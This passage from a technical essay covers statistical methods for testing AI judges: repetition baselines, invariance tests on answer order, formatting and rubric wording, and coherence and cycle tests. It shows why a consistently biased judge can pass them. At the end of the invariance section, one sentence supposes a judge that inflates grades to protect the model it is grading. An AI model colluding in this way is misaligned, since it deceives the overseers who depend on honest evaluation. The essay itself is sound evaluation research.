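Judges also change their verdicts when nothing in the input has changed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times on the same comparisons, with a fixed model version and a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. On Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 0.13% of verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 5–10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped on 4.9% of verdicts overall, but on about 40% in the comparisons where it flipped at least once, so about one comparison in eight accounted for all of its flips.

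These judges ran on a commercial cloud service, where the hardware and the other requests in a batch may affect the result. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran four small judges on their own machines and saw no flips when they repeated 100 comparisons. A tester therefore has to measure the baseline in the same set-up as the test itself:

1. Choose a change and write down why it is irrelevant to the criterion.
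2. Have people who understand the criterion confirm that each altered answer deserves the same grade as the original, and discard the pairs that fail.
3. Have the judge score each original twice and each altered version once, with the same model, prompt and settings.
4. Count how often the second verdict on the original differs from the first, and how often the verdict on the altered version does.
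5. Subtract the repetition rate from the rate after the change. The result is the excess flip rate.

Suppose a judge passes or fails 400 answers. If 24 verdicts (6%) flip when the judging is simply repeated and 44 (11%) flip after reformatting, the excess flip rate is 5 percentage points. The next step is to check whether chance could explain the excess.

| | Flips after reformatting | Does not flip after reformatting | Total |
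|---|---|---|---|
| Flips on repetition | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Does not flip on repetition | 30 | 346 | 376 |
| Total | 44 | 356 | 400 |

McNemar's test, a paired test, uses only the 40 answers that flipped in one condition and not in the other. If reformatting had no effect, the second verdict on the original and the verdict on the reformatted version would be interchangeable, so each of the 40 flips would be equally likely to occur in either condition. Of these flips, 30 occurred after reformatting and 10 on repetition. If reformatting had no effect, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.2%.

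The 6% and 11% rates come from the same 400 answers, and close calls tend to flip in both conditions. An ordinary comparison would be wrong here because it treats the verdicts as coming from two separate sets of 400 answers, which gives a probability of 1.1%. The correct probability depends heavily on how many answers flipped in both conditions. If all 24 answers that flipped on repetition had also flipped after reformatting, 20 answers would have flipped only after reformatting and none only on repetition, a split with a probability of about one in 500,000.

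### The order of the answers

The easiest invariance test for pairwise judges is to swap the order of the two answers. This leaves their wording unchanged, so it can't affect their quality. In the 100 comparisons where repetition caused no flips, Shaik and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed which one the judge preferred in 19 to 47 cases, depending on the judge.

On a larger set of 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct verdicts, the judges flipped on 31–50% of pairs. By the formula above, a judge that flips on half of the pairs is at most 75% accurate. Even when the judges kept their preference, they were right on only 60–69% of pairs. Shaik and colleagues could partly predict the flips from the judge's activations before its first verdict. This might make some of the second round of judging unnecessary, but it requires access to the model's internals.

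Most larger judges are steadier. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder benchmark. A low flip rate on easy material therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on difficult material.

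Norman and colleagues also measured position bias, which is how far the win share of the answer shown first departs from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, even though Qwen's reliability on repetition was 0.992. Some of these figures probably include another effect, such as ties. Llama's reported bias is 0.057, but its flip rate of 7.7% allows at most 0.039, because each flipped pair can shift the first answer's share by no more than half a pair.

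Position bias and the flip rate measure different things. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first in 10% of pairs, and whichever comes second in another 10%, has no position bias, but it flips on 20% of pairs.

### Changes to the answer

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, built software that automatically creates altered versions of an answer. Three alterations change only blank lines, spaces or indentation. Others paraphrase, expand or shorten the answer. For a directional test, the software rewrites the answer to reverse its correct label, for example by making it break the rubric.

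They tested four judges on student essays from the PERSUADE collection, scored from 1 to 6, and on responses to dangerous requests from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS. These are the average shares of verdicts that matched the expected grade:

| Version of the answer | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, scored repeatedly | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout changed (three kinds) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
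| Paraphrased | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Expanded | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Correct label reversed | not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes harm judges more than wording changes do, but only the HarmBench results clearly support this. The essay results are weaker evidence, because the judges matched the expected score about as rarely when the essay had not changed (first row of the table). On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more damage than any layout change.

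These scores measure accuracy as well as stability. A judge that gives an essay the same wrong score before and after a layout change is stable but fails this test. To isolate the effect of the layout, the tester has to compare the judge's verdict on each altered essay with its verdict on the original.

The samples were small too. Dev and colleagues report choosing ten answers from each of the three collections, so one verdict by one judge shifts an average by 2.5 points. The reported sample size is doubtful for HarmBench, where some judges scored 53.33%, which is impossible with ten answers but fits 8 out of 15.

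If the rewriting worked, the results for reversed labels are more worrying than those for layout. On FORTRESS, the judges gave the new correct verdict only half the time.

In pairwise comparisons, formatting can matter far more than the order of the answers. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* reports a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76 in five judges, but a position bias of at most 0.04. The judges mostly preferred markdown (headings, bold type and bullet points) to plain prose. They differed on length. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

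### Changes to the rubric

A tester can also reword the judge's instructions and leave the answer unchanged. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then call the behaviour safe or unsafe. An AI model rewrote the policy in three ways that should preserve its meaning: restructuring sentences, replacing words with synonyms, or moving exceptions from individual clauses to a section at the front. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, such as the strength of each duty and the verdict in doubtful cases. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found no difference on any point.

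For the directional test, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. In the table, the three middle columns give excess flip rates, and the other two give plain flip rates:

| Judge | Repetition | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
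| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

All five judges passed the directional test. Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 went from unsafe to safe. For Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini, the equivalent rewrites also changed more verdicts than noise would explain. Weng and colleagues report figures in which the policy change affected every judge much more than the rewrites did, although they describe the two effects as comparable in strength.

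GPT-5.4-mini flipped its verdict on 7–9% of cases after each equivalent rewrite, but it also flipped on 6.8% when it judged the same cases again with no rewrite. The rewrites therefore appear to cause few of the flips.

Weng and colleagues also rate GPT-5.6 Sol as "Fragile", although the equivalent rewrites caused no excess flips. They base the rating on the 31% of its flips that occurred in clear cases after an equivalent rewrite, a share they did not correct for noise. About half of the cases were clear, and three of the study's five kinds of rewrite were equivalent, so about 30% of randomly scattered flips would fall into this group. The data therefore give little reason to think that wording affects this judge.

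An invariance test can expose a fault in a judge without showing which of two verdicts is wrong. In one clear case, an agent correctly refused an illegal request. A judge called the refusal unsafe every time under the original policy, but correctly called it safe after the policy's exceptions were moved to the front.

Results for one rubric may not hold for another. Among the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess flip rate under the first policy and the highest under a second one. A developer should therefore run the test with the rubric the judge will use.

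### Who decides what is irrelevant

An invariance test produces a false positive when the change was actually relevant. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests of three language models, with an average failure rate of 18%. Only about 62% of the 937 failures checked by hand were real faults. In some of the others, a paraphrase had changed the meaning, or the model had given two different but acceptable outputs. If the checked failures were typical, the true failure rate was about 11%.

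Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the 300 responses and also had a model write ten variations of each, which they treat as having the same meaning. But one variation had to be more enthusiastic and another more cautious. More enthusiasm can make financial advice less safe, and added caution can count as a warning, so a judge that changed its verdict may have been right. The researchers also ran the judges at their default temperatures and did not subtract a repetition baseline, so some of the inconsistency may be noise.

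Raw agreement is as misleading here as it was for pairs of judges, so the researchers also report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. GPT-4o-mini gave matching safety verdicts on different versions of a response 98.9% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.13. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched only 84.8% of the time but had an alpha of 0.65. GPT-4o-mini's alpha was low because it gave nearly every response the same verdict, and when it did give a different one, it seldom repeated it for other versions of that response.

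Formatting matters in some tasks. Removing paragraph breaks can make an essay harder to read, and changing the indentation of Python code can change what the program does. Ludwick and Hsiao point out that formatting may be irrelevant to whether a summary is faithful to its source but relevant to whether it is professional. Similarly, adding a relevant detail should lower a score for concision and may raise a score for coverage.

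Their system, SANE, therefore designs tests for each judge instead of using a fixed list. An AI agent reads the judge's instructions, its code and some sample inputs. It identifies the abilities the criterion requires, then proposes changes to the text and predicts how each should affect the score. Three votes by GPT-5.2 decide whether a proposed change suits the criterion, whether the altered text contains the change, and whether the prediction applies to that text. Only 57% of the potential test cases met all three conditions, so a tester who skipped these checks would run many invalid tests.

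Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with Dev and colleagues' older software on five criteria, including faithfulness and toxicity. SANE produced 108 suitable kinds of change, and the older software produced seven. After the checks, 31 of SANE's 77 usable groups of tests found a fault, compared with 10 of 21 for the older software.

Some of these faults may be noise. The judge scored each text only once, and a group of up to ten cases counted as finding a fault if even one case failed. If noise caused 3% of cases to fail, about a quarter of ten-case groups would contain a failure. The tests allow a small margin for noise, but this doesn't replace measuring how much each judge's scores vary for the same text.

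The best evidence for SANE comes from a comparison with human labels. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models by how often they passed the faithfulness tests, and again by how well they separated summaries that people had labelled faithful from those labelled unfaithful. The two rankings correlated at 0.85, compared with 0.10 for the older software. For faithfulness at least, models that pass well-chosen tests more often also tend to be more accurate.

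AI models still decided which changes were irrelevant, and a misunderstanding shared by the agent and GPT-5.2 would go unnoticed. Whoever wrote the criterion should make that decision, because only that person can say whether neat formatting should earn points. They should make it before the scoring, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons to discount an embarrassing failure.

### Corruption or ordinary fragility

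A judge that fails a valid invariance test has let something irrelevant affect its verdict. Often this is ordinary fragility, in which small changes alter close verdicts in either direction. Corruption is systematic, so the tester should check whether the changed verdicts favour one side.

Random noise turns about as many passes into fails as fails into passes. In the example with 400 answers, suppose 35 of the 44 flips after reformatting went from pass to fail. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tries, so the new format almost certainly lowers grades. A split of 22 to 22 would suggest that the new format makes verdicts less stable without making the judge harsher or more lenient.

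*BayesJudge* (2026) reports such a count for judges that compared summaries in both orders. It covers only the comparisons in which the order affected the verdict:

| Judge | Always chose the first | Always chose the second | Other inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly has a systematic bias towards the second summary. DeepSeek's preference is much weaker, and more of its inconsistency looks like fragility. Claude's bias may depend on the material, since Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of only 0.041 for the same model on MT-Bench.

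Weng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added version numbers and committee notes to a safety policy. Most of the verdicts that changed went from safe to unsafe, perhaps because the additions made the policy seem stricter. These biases meet the definition of corruption, but they are probably accidental. The direction of the changes alone cannot show whether somebody planted a bias.

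An invariance test covers only the features that the tester changes. A judge that rewards self-praise can pass every test that varies order, spacing or rubric wording, and will fail only when the tester adds or removes self-praise. A judge that inflates grades to protect the model it is grading may fail only when the tester changes what that model stands to lose.

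## Verdicts that must fit together

A coherence test checks whether one judge's verdicts on different questions, such as whether A is better than B and whether B is better than C, could all be true at once. If they couldn't, at least one is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal which. The test can use verdicts the judge has already given, whereas an invariance test needs an altered text, and somebody has to decide what to alter.

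### A proposal for tasks that people cannot mark

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such tests for tasks where people cannot supply the right answer. The rules have the form "if P holds for the inputs, Q must hold for the correct outputs". For example, a team must survive the group stage to win the World Cup, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving that stage. Rewording a question is a special case in which the outputs must be the same.

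The first test was on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. An engine's evaluation of a position assumes best play by both sides, so it should hardly change after the engine's recommended move. The evaluation changed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.03% of 400,000 positions. In one game, Black's estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to zero after the recommended move.

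They also asked two OpenAI models to forecast events. The table gives the share of tests with a strong violation. For the last column, they prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and then answer both together.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, special prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
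| Records and running totals move in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The last row looks worse than it is because the rules have different thresholds for a strong violation. For the first rule, a strong violation means missing 100% by more than 20 percentage points. For Bayes' rule, the two ways of calculating the chance that both events happen need to differ by only 4 points.

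In the legal test, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. The researchers then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model first refused bail, then changed its decision when the record got worse.

These error rates are out of date because the language models are several generations old. Rules of the same form still apply to any judge that gives more than one verdict.

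### Three tests on one table of verdicts

Suppose a judge scores four answers from 1 to 10 and then compares every pair:

| Pair | Scores | Preferred answer | Do the scores agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 and 7 | A | yes |
| A and C | 8 and 6 | C | no |
| A and D | 8 and 5 | A | yes |
| B and C | 7 and 6 | B | yes |
| B and D | 7 and 5 | B | yes |
| C and D | 6 and 5 | D | no |

1. The score-comparison test checks that the answer with the higher score wins the comparison. This judge fails on two of the six pairs.
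2. The transitivity test looks for cycles. A beats B and B beats C, so A should beat C, but C beats A. There is a second cycle, in which A beats D, D beats C and C beats A. The other two groups of three are fine.
3. The third test counts the fewest verdicts that would have to change to give a valid ranking. Here the number is one, because reversing the verdict on A and C gives the order A, B, D, C.

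The third number is a lower bound on the judge's errors. Whatever the true ranking is, at least one of the six verdicts is wrong. The verdict on A and C looks like the wrong one, but if it is right, at least two others are wrong.

Nobody has to inspect every group of three to count the cycles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula:

cycles = number of triples − sum of w(w − 1)/2

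where w is the number of comparisons each answer won. It works because every triple without a cycle has exactly one answer that beats the other two. In the example the answers won 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, so there are 4 − 2 = 2 cycles.

The statisticians Kendall and Smith introduced the coefficient of consistency to measure the reliability of human judges. It equals 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the largest possible number of cycles. The coefficient is a crude measure when there are only a few answers. Four answers can have at most two cycles, so the coefficient here is 0, the worst possible value, even though changing one verdict would remove both cycles.

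A reward model can't fail the transitivity test because it gives each answer a number, and numbers always form a ranking. The test is therefore useful only for judges that compare answers directly.

### What a coin-flipping judge would score

A cycle rate is the share of triples that form a cycle. A judge that flips a coin for every comparison, with no ties, has a cycle rate of 25%, because three comparisons have eight equally likely outcomes and two of them are cycles. A rate of 20% is therefore close to what guessing would produce.

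The baseline depends on the rules of the test, so rates from studies with different rules are not comparable. A judge that can also call a tie, and picks each of the three verdicts at random with equal probability, contradicts itself 52% of the time (14 of 27 outcomes). If the test counts sets of five answers with at least one contradiction, a judge that flips a coin and cannot call ties fails on 88% of sets.

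A simple model connects cycles to errors. Suppose a true ranking exists and the judge gets each comparison wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The expected cycle rate is then

e × (1 − e)

so a judge that is wrong 10% of the time has a cycle rate of 9%. Real judges are likelier to make mistakes when two answers are close in quality, and these mistakes often leave no trace. If a judge reverses two neighbours in the true ranking, the result is simply another valid ranking. The transitivity test is therefore weak against the commonest kind of honest mistake.

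### Contradictions that come from rounding and ties

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of contradiction on questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, and assessed accuracy against human-checked verdicts. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scores and comparisons conflicted on 23.3% of pairs. Among sets of five answers, 15.2% contained a cycle or an inconsistent tie.

Some conflicts come from a coarse scale. If a judge's average scores for two answers would be 4.3 and 3.8, both may get a 4. The judge may still prefer the first in a direct comparison, and the test counts this as a conflict. Wang and colleagues had the judge score on a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. This reduced the conflicts to 14.9%.

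Most of the contradictions between comparisons involved ties. Under the usual procedure, the judge compares each pair in both orders, and the tester records a tie if the two verdicts differ. These artificial ties don't behave like real ones, since A can tie with B and B with C while A clearly beats C.

The repair uses the judge's probabilities instead. Suppose the judge gives A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second, while B gets 15% and 50%. The old procedure records a tie. The new one adds up the probabilities, 120 for A against 65 for B, and declares A the winner. These are the results:

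| Judge | Contradictory sets of five | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

For the 70B model, the repair removed 71% of the contradictory sets but only 6% of the errors. Part of the gain in accuracy also comes from the scoring method. A tie counts as wrong whenever one answer is really better, so replacing ties with guesses would also raise accuracy.

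### The fewest changes in practice

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sage, a test suite that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question, and a program finds the smallest number of verdicts that must change to give a valid ranking, with ties allowed. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version.

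The table shows three of the 13 judges and a group of graduate students who judged 50 of the questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages for the hard version.

| Judge | Changes needed, easy | Changes needed, hard | Changes that order flips alone require, hard | Highest possible accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.09 | 4.08 | 3.75 | 86% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2.16 | 6.70 | 6.54 | 78% |
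| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.41 | 8.87 | 8.60 | 70% |
| Graduate students | 2.24 | 6.52 | 4.98 | 78% |

When a judge's verdict on a pair depends on the order in which the two items are shown, at least one of the two verdicts must change to make them consistent. These order flips account for 92–98% of the changes that the three models' verdicts need in the hard version. Sage's measure of overall coherence therefore mostly measures order flips, which a simple swap test would also find. Cycles may be more common than the remaining 2–8% suggests, because a pair with conflicting verdicts can be settled in whichever direction removes a cycle.

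On 599 questions with known correct verdicts, judges that needed more changes also made more errors, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This makes Sage a reasonable way to choose among ordinary judges. But the 13 models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stronger models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of how well the test would detect a strong model with a bias.

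Feng and colleagues also conclude from the students' results that human judgment is a fragile gold standard. Comparing the students with the models is unfair to the students, because different people judged the two orders of each pair, while each model judged both. The students' contradictions therefore include ordinary disagreement between people.

Scores and comparisons also disagreed in Sage. On the hard version, GPT-5 Chat's scores agreed with its comparisons on 41.5% of pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's on 32.5%. Two unrelated sets of verdicts would agree half the time if there were no ties, so ties probably explain many of the mismatches. A judge's result on one coherence test does not predict its result on another. Llama 3.1 8B was the worst of the 13 judges at comparisons, but its scores and comparisons agreed on 40.3% of pairs, more than Gemini's.

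### Cycles that an average hides

To see where cycles occur, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles on four criteria, such as coherence and fluency. That gives 56 triples of summaries per article. Depending on the judge and the criterion, only 0.8–4.1% of triples formed cycles on average, but 33–67% of the articles had at least one cycle.

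Gupta and Kumar argue that the low averages hide serious inconsistency. The share of articles with a cycle is weak evidence for this, because each article has 56 triples and any of them could be a cycle. If 0.8% of triples were cycles, scattered at random, about 36% of articles would have at least one. Llama 3.1 70B, which had that rate when judging coherence, had cycles in 33% of articles.

Mistral Small 3.1 is a better example, with an average cycle rate of 4.1% for coherence. On one article, 17 of the 56 triples were cycles, more than the 14 expected from random choices. That article accounted for about a quarter of the judge's coherence cycles. A developer who saw only the average would not know that the judge's ranking for this article was worthless.

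The researchers also tried to repair the rankings by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to make them fit together, a method that uses no information about which verdicts were wrong. For coherence, this brought one judge's ranking of the eight summarisation systems closer to the human ranking, moved another's further away and left two unchanged. Both changes amounted to one pair of systems out of 28.

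### Can an honest judge have cyclic preferences?

The transitivity test assumes that a sound judge would never produce a cycle. This is doubtful when quality has several dimensions. Suppose three criteria rank three answers as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A judge that applies three criteria correctly and prefers whichever answer wins on two of them can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for elections in 1785. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models by majority vote among measurements such as accuracy, running time and output length, and found that such cycles were widespread. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) also links cycles to searches in which a document can be relevant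 in several valid ways.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports evidence of such mixtures inside single models. On each of four tasks, seven models compared every pair of 50 items many times. In nearly all cases, one ranking plus random noise could not explain the contradictions, even when the prompt and the order of the items stayed the same. A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted unseen comparisons better, especially in moral dilemmas.

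However, two of the tasks were factual, and most of the models still needed several rankings to describe their verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes ranked Denver third among 50 American cities by population and sometimes 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, since population is a single number and reasonable differences in values cannot explain the discrepancy. A mixture of rankings can therefore come from several coherent views or from several persistent mistakes, and we cannot tell which from the cycles alone.

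The objection does not excuse cycles when a judge's verdicts must produce a ranking. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) cites work on the AlpacaEval benchmark in which cycles made the ranking of systems depend on which one served as the baseline. Whoever writes the rubric can prevent honest cycles by giving each criterion a fixed weight, because weighted totals can always be ranked. The tester can also test one criterion at a time, since a cycle in accuracy alone is much harder to defend than a cycle in overall quality.

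Holding a judge's criteria fixed makes its verdicts only a little more coherent. Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their standards from pair to pair, so they had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every comparison. This reduced order flips by 16.1% and the number of changes needed by 11.0%.

### What a rise or fall suggests

The most common innocent reason for a rise in incoherence is that the answers have become more alike. All 13 judges in Sage did worse on the hard version, where one model had written all the answers. If contradictions have also increased on a fixed set of old answers, the judge itself has become noisier or less steady in its criteria. For example, Wang and colleagues found that 37% of sets were contradictory when judged by Llama 3.1 8B, and 64% when judged by a version that DeepSeek had retrained for reasoning. They suspect that the retraining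 had damaged its ability to judge.

A fall in violations is harder to interpret. The answers may have become easier to tell apart, the developer may have changed how the test records ties, or the judge may have adopted a simpler way of deciding. Fluri and colleagues think GPT-3.5 Turbo was fairly consistent about bail because each case had only a few features, which made simple rules easy to apply, and they note that such decisions need not be legally correct. A fall may also be limited to one consistency rule. Their special prompt for GPT-4 nearly eliminated violations of the rule it targeted, but the other two rules they tested showed no improvement.

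Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, give a direct comparison of coherence and accuracy for judges of long answers:

| Judge | Cycle rate | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 68.3% |

GPT-4o made less than a third as many cycles as Gemini but agreed with people only about one percentage point more often. If its disagreements with people were independent errors, the formula above would give a cycle rate of about 21%. The actual rate was much lower, so most of the disagreements are consistent with GPT-4o having its own ranking. Close calls and inconsistent human preferences probably explain part of this gap. A steady preference for length may explain some of the rest, since GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of its 419 disagreements with people.

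A judge can be perfectly coherent and completely biased. Coherence also doesn't guarantee stability. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge could invent a random ranking, answer every comparison according to it and produce no cycles, then invent a different ranking the next day. They tested three small models on four datasets, ranking homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama 3 8B was the most coherent on all four, but it was never the most stable when they repeated the ranking, and on two datasets it was the least stable.

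## Biases that pass every consistency test

Repetition, reordering and searching for cycles all detect bad judges by finding contradictions in their verdicts. The main objection to using forensic tests on judges is that a judge with a consistent bias may not contradict itself at all.

### The argument

1. A biased judge gives each answer the score an honest judge would give, plus a fixed bonus if the answer has a certain feature.
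2. None of the tests adds or removes that feature.
3. The result is still a single number for each answer.
4. Therefore the biased judge passes every test that the honest judge passes.

Suppose the bonus is two points for self-praise:

| Answer | Praises itself | Honest score | Biased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 7 | 7 |
| B | yes | 6 | 8 |
| C | no | 5 | 5 |
| D | yes | 4 | 6 |

The biased judge wrongly ranks B above A and D above C, but no consistency test distinguishes it from the honest judge. Both judges repeat their scores exactly, and neither can produce a cycle because each gives one number per answer. Reformatting B leaves its self-praise in place, so if the honest judge's score stays at 6, the biased judge's stays at 8. If a tester deletes an important fact from B and the honest judge's score drops to 5, the biased judge's drops to 7, and both pass the directional test.

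In general, an edit changes the biased score by

change in honest score + change in bonus

and the last term is zero whenever the edit leaves the feature alone.

An extreme case is a judge that ignores quality and always prefers the longer answer. If it compares four answers of 150, 220, 310 and 400 words, they win 0, 1, 2 and 3 comparisons, and the formula for cycles gives 4 − (0 + 0 + 1 + 3) = 0 cycles. An honest judge that makes random mistakes will produce some cycles, so a developer who chose between the two by counting cycles would pick the judge that prefers longer answers.

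*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite must add up to 100%. The paper studies a method that trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activations, to extract the model's knowledge without using any correct answers. The training rewards the classifier for obeying this rule and for being confident. But a classifier can get a perfect score in this training by tracking any yes/no feature of the questions, even one unrelated to the correct answers, as long as it answers "yes" with certainty when the feature is present and "no" with certainty when it is absent.

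The theorem shows only that such classifiers exist, so the researchers also tested whether training finds them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews and trained classifiers meant to separate positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many classifiers separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports a more realistic case. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, the labels from nearly all the methods followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

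People can be consistent and wrong too. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% correct.

### Do the premises hold?

The bonus can vary from answer to answer, as long as the tests' edits don't change it. But a large bonus on a short scale can be detected. If scores stop at 10, an answer that deserves a 9 and gets a two-point bonus receives a 10. If the answer is made worse, so that it deserves an 8, it still receives a 10, and the judge fails the directional test.

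The premise about a single number holds for reward models but not for every judge that compares answers directly. Suppose a judge picks the better answer unless the other one is more than 100 words longer, in which case it picks the longer one:

| Answer | Quality | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 100 |
| B | 7 | 180 |
| C | 6 | 260 |

Suppose a judge favors the longer answer only when the difference in length is large. A beats B and B beats C, because each pair differs by only 80 words, but C beats A because C is 160 words longer. This bias is perfectly repeatable, but the transitivity test can still catch it. The tester could not tell from the cycle that length was the cause.

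The premise that no test varies the feature is the easiest to attack. A tester who suspects that self-praise sways the judge can add it to some answers and check whether the verdicts change. This is an ordinary invariance test, and the biased judge fails it. A test of another feature is no substitute. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports on a judge called Jev 1.13 that gave the same verdict every time it saw the same prompt. It also kept all of its verdicts in a test of wordiness, but only 63% in a test of emotional tone.

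### Repeatable judges with a large bias

Norman and colleagues designed *Reliability without Validity* partly to look for judges that are both stable and biased. They ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. They also measured repeatability for 16 of the judges by having each assess every pair three to five times in both orders. They set the temperature to zero and turned off caching so that the system could not return a stored verdict. Before testing the newest models, they predicted that at least one judge would have a reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10.

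Two judges showed position bias despite high reliability. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125. Qwen was the most repeatable judge but one of the least accurate. Its agreement with the correct verdicts on JudgeBench, corrected for chance, was 0.289, compared with 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Norman and colleagues call this a paradox, but swapping the answers immediately revealed the bias. Position is easy to test because it is a well-known source of bias.

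The same study reports that length hardly matters to any judge. For all 21, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, and for 17 of them it was below 0.005. These numbers look too small. With 2,391 pairs, a judge that ignores length would typically show a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative, by chance alone. The judges saw the same pairs, so their chance errors would be related, but it is still odd that all 21 came so close to zero. The analysis may have swapped the answers without reversing the difference in length, which would make the correlations from the two orders cancel out. The result is therefore weak evidence that judges no longer favour long answers.

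Stable errors are also common outside judging. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and financial reports, along with reworded, translated or reordered versions. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) were highly consistent across the versions. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

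About 90% of all the answers were highly consistent, so if consistency had nothing to do with accuracy, about 90% of the errors would have been highly consistent too. The actual share was 60%. The error rate was 6% among the highly consistent answers and 34% among the others. Consistency is therefore a useful sign that an answer is right, but keeping only the highly consistent answers would still leave most of the errors in place.

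### What survives of the objection

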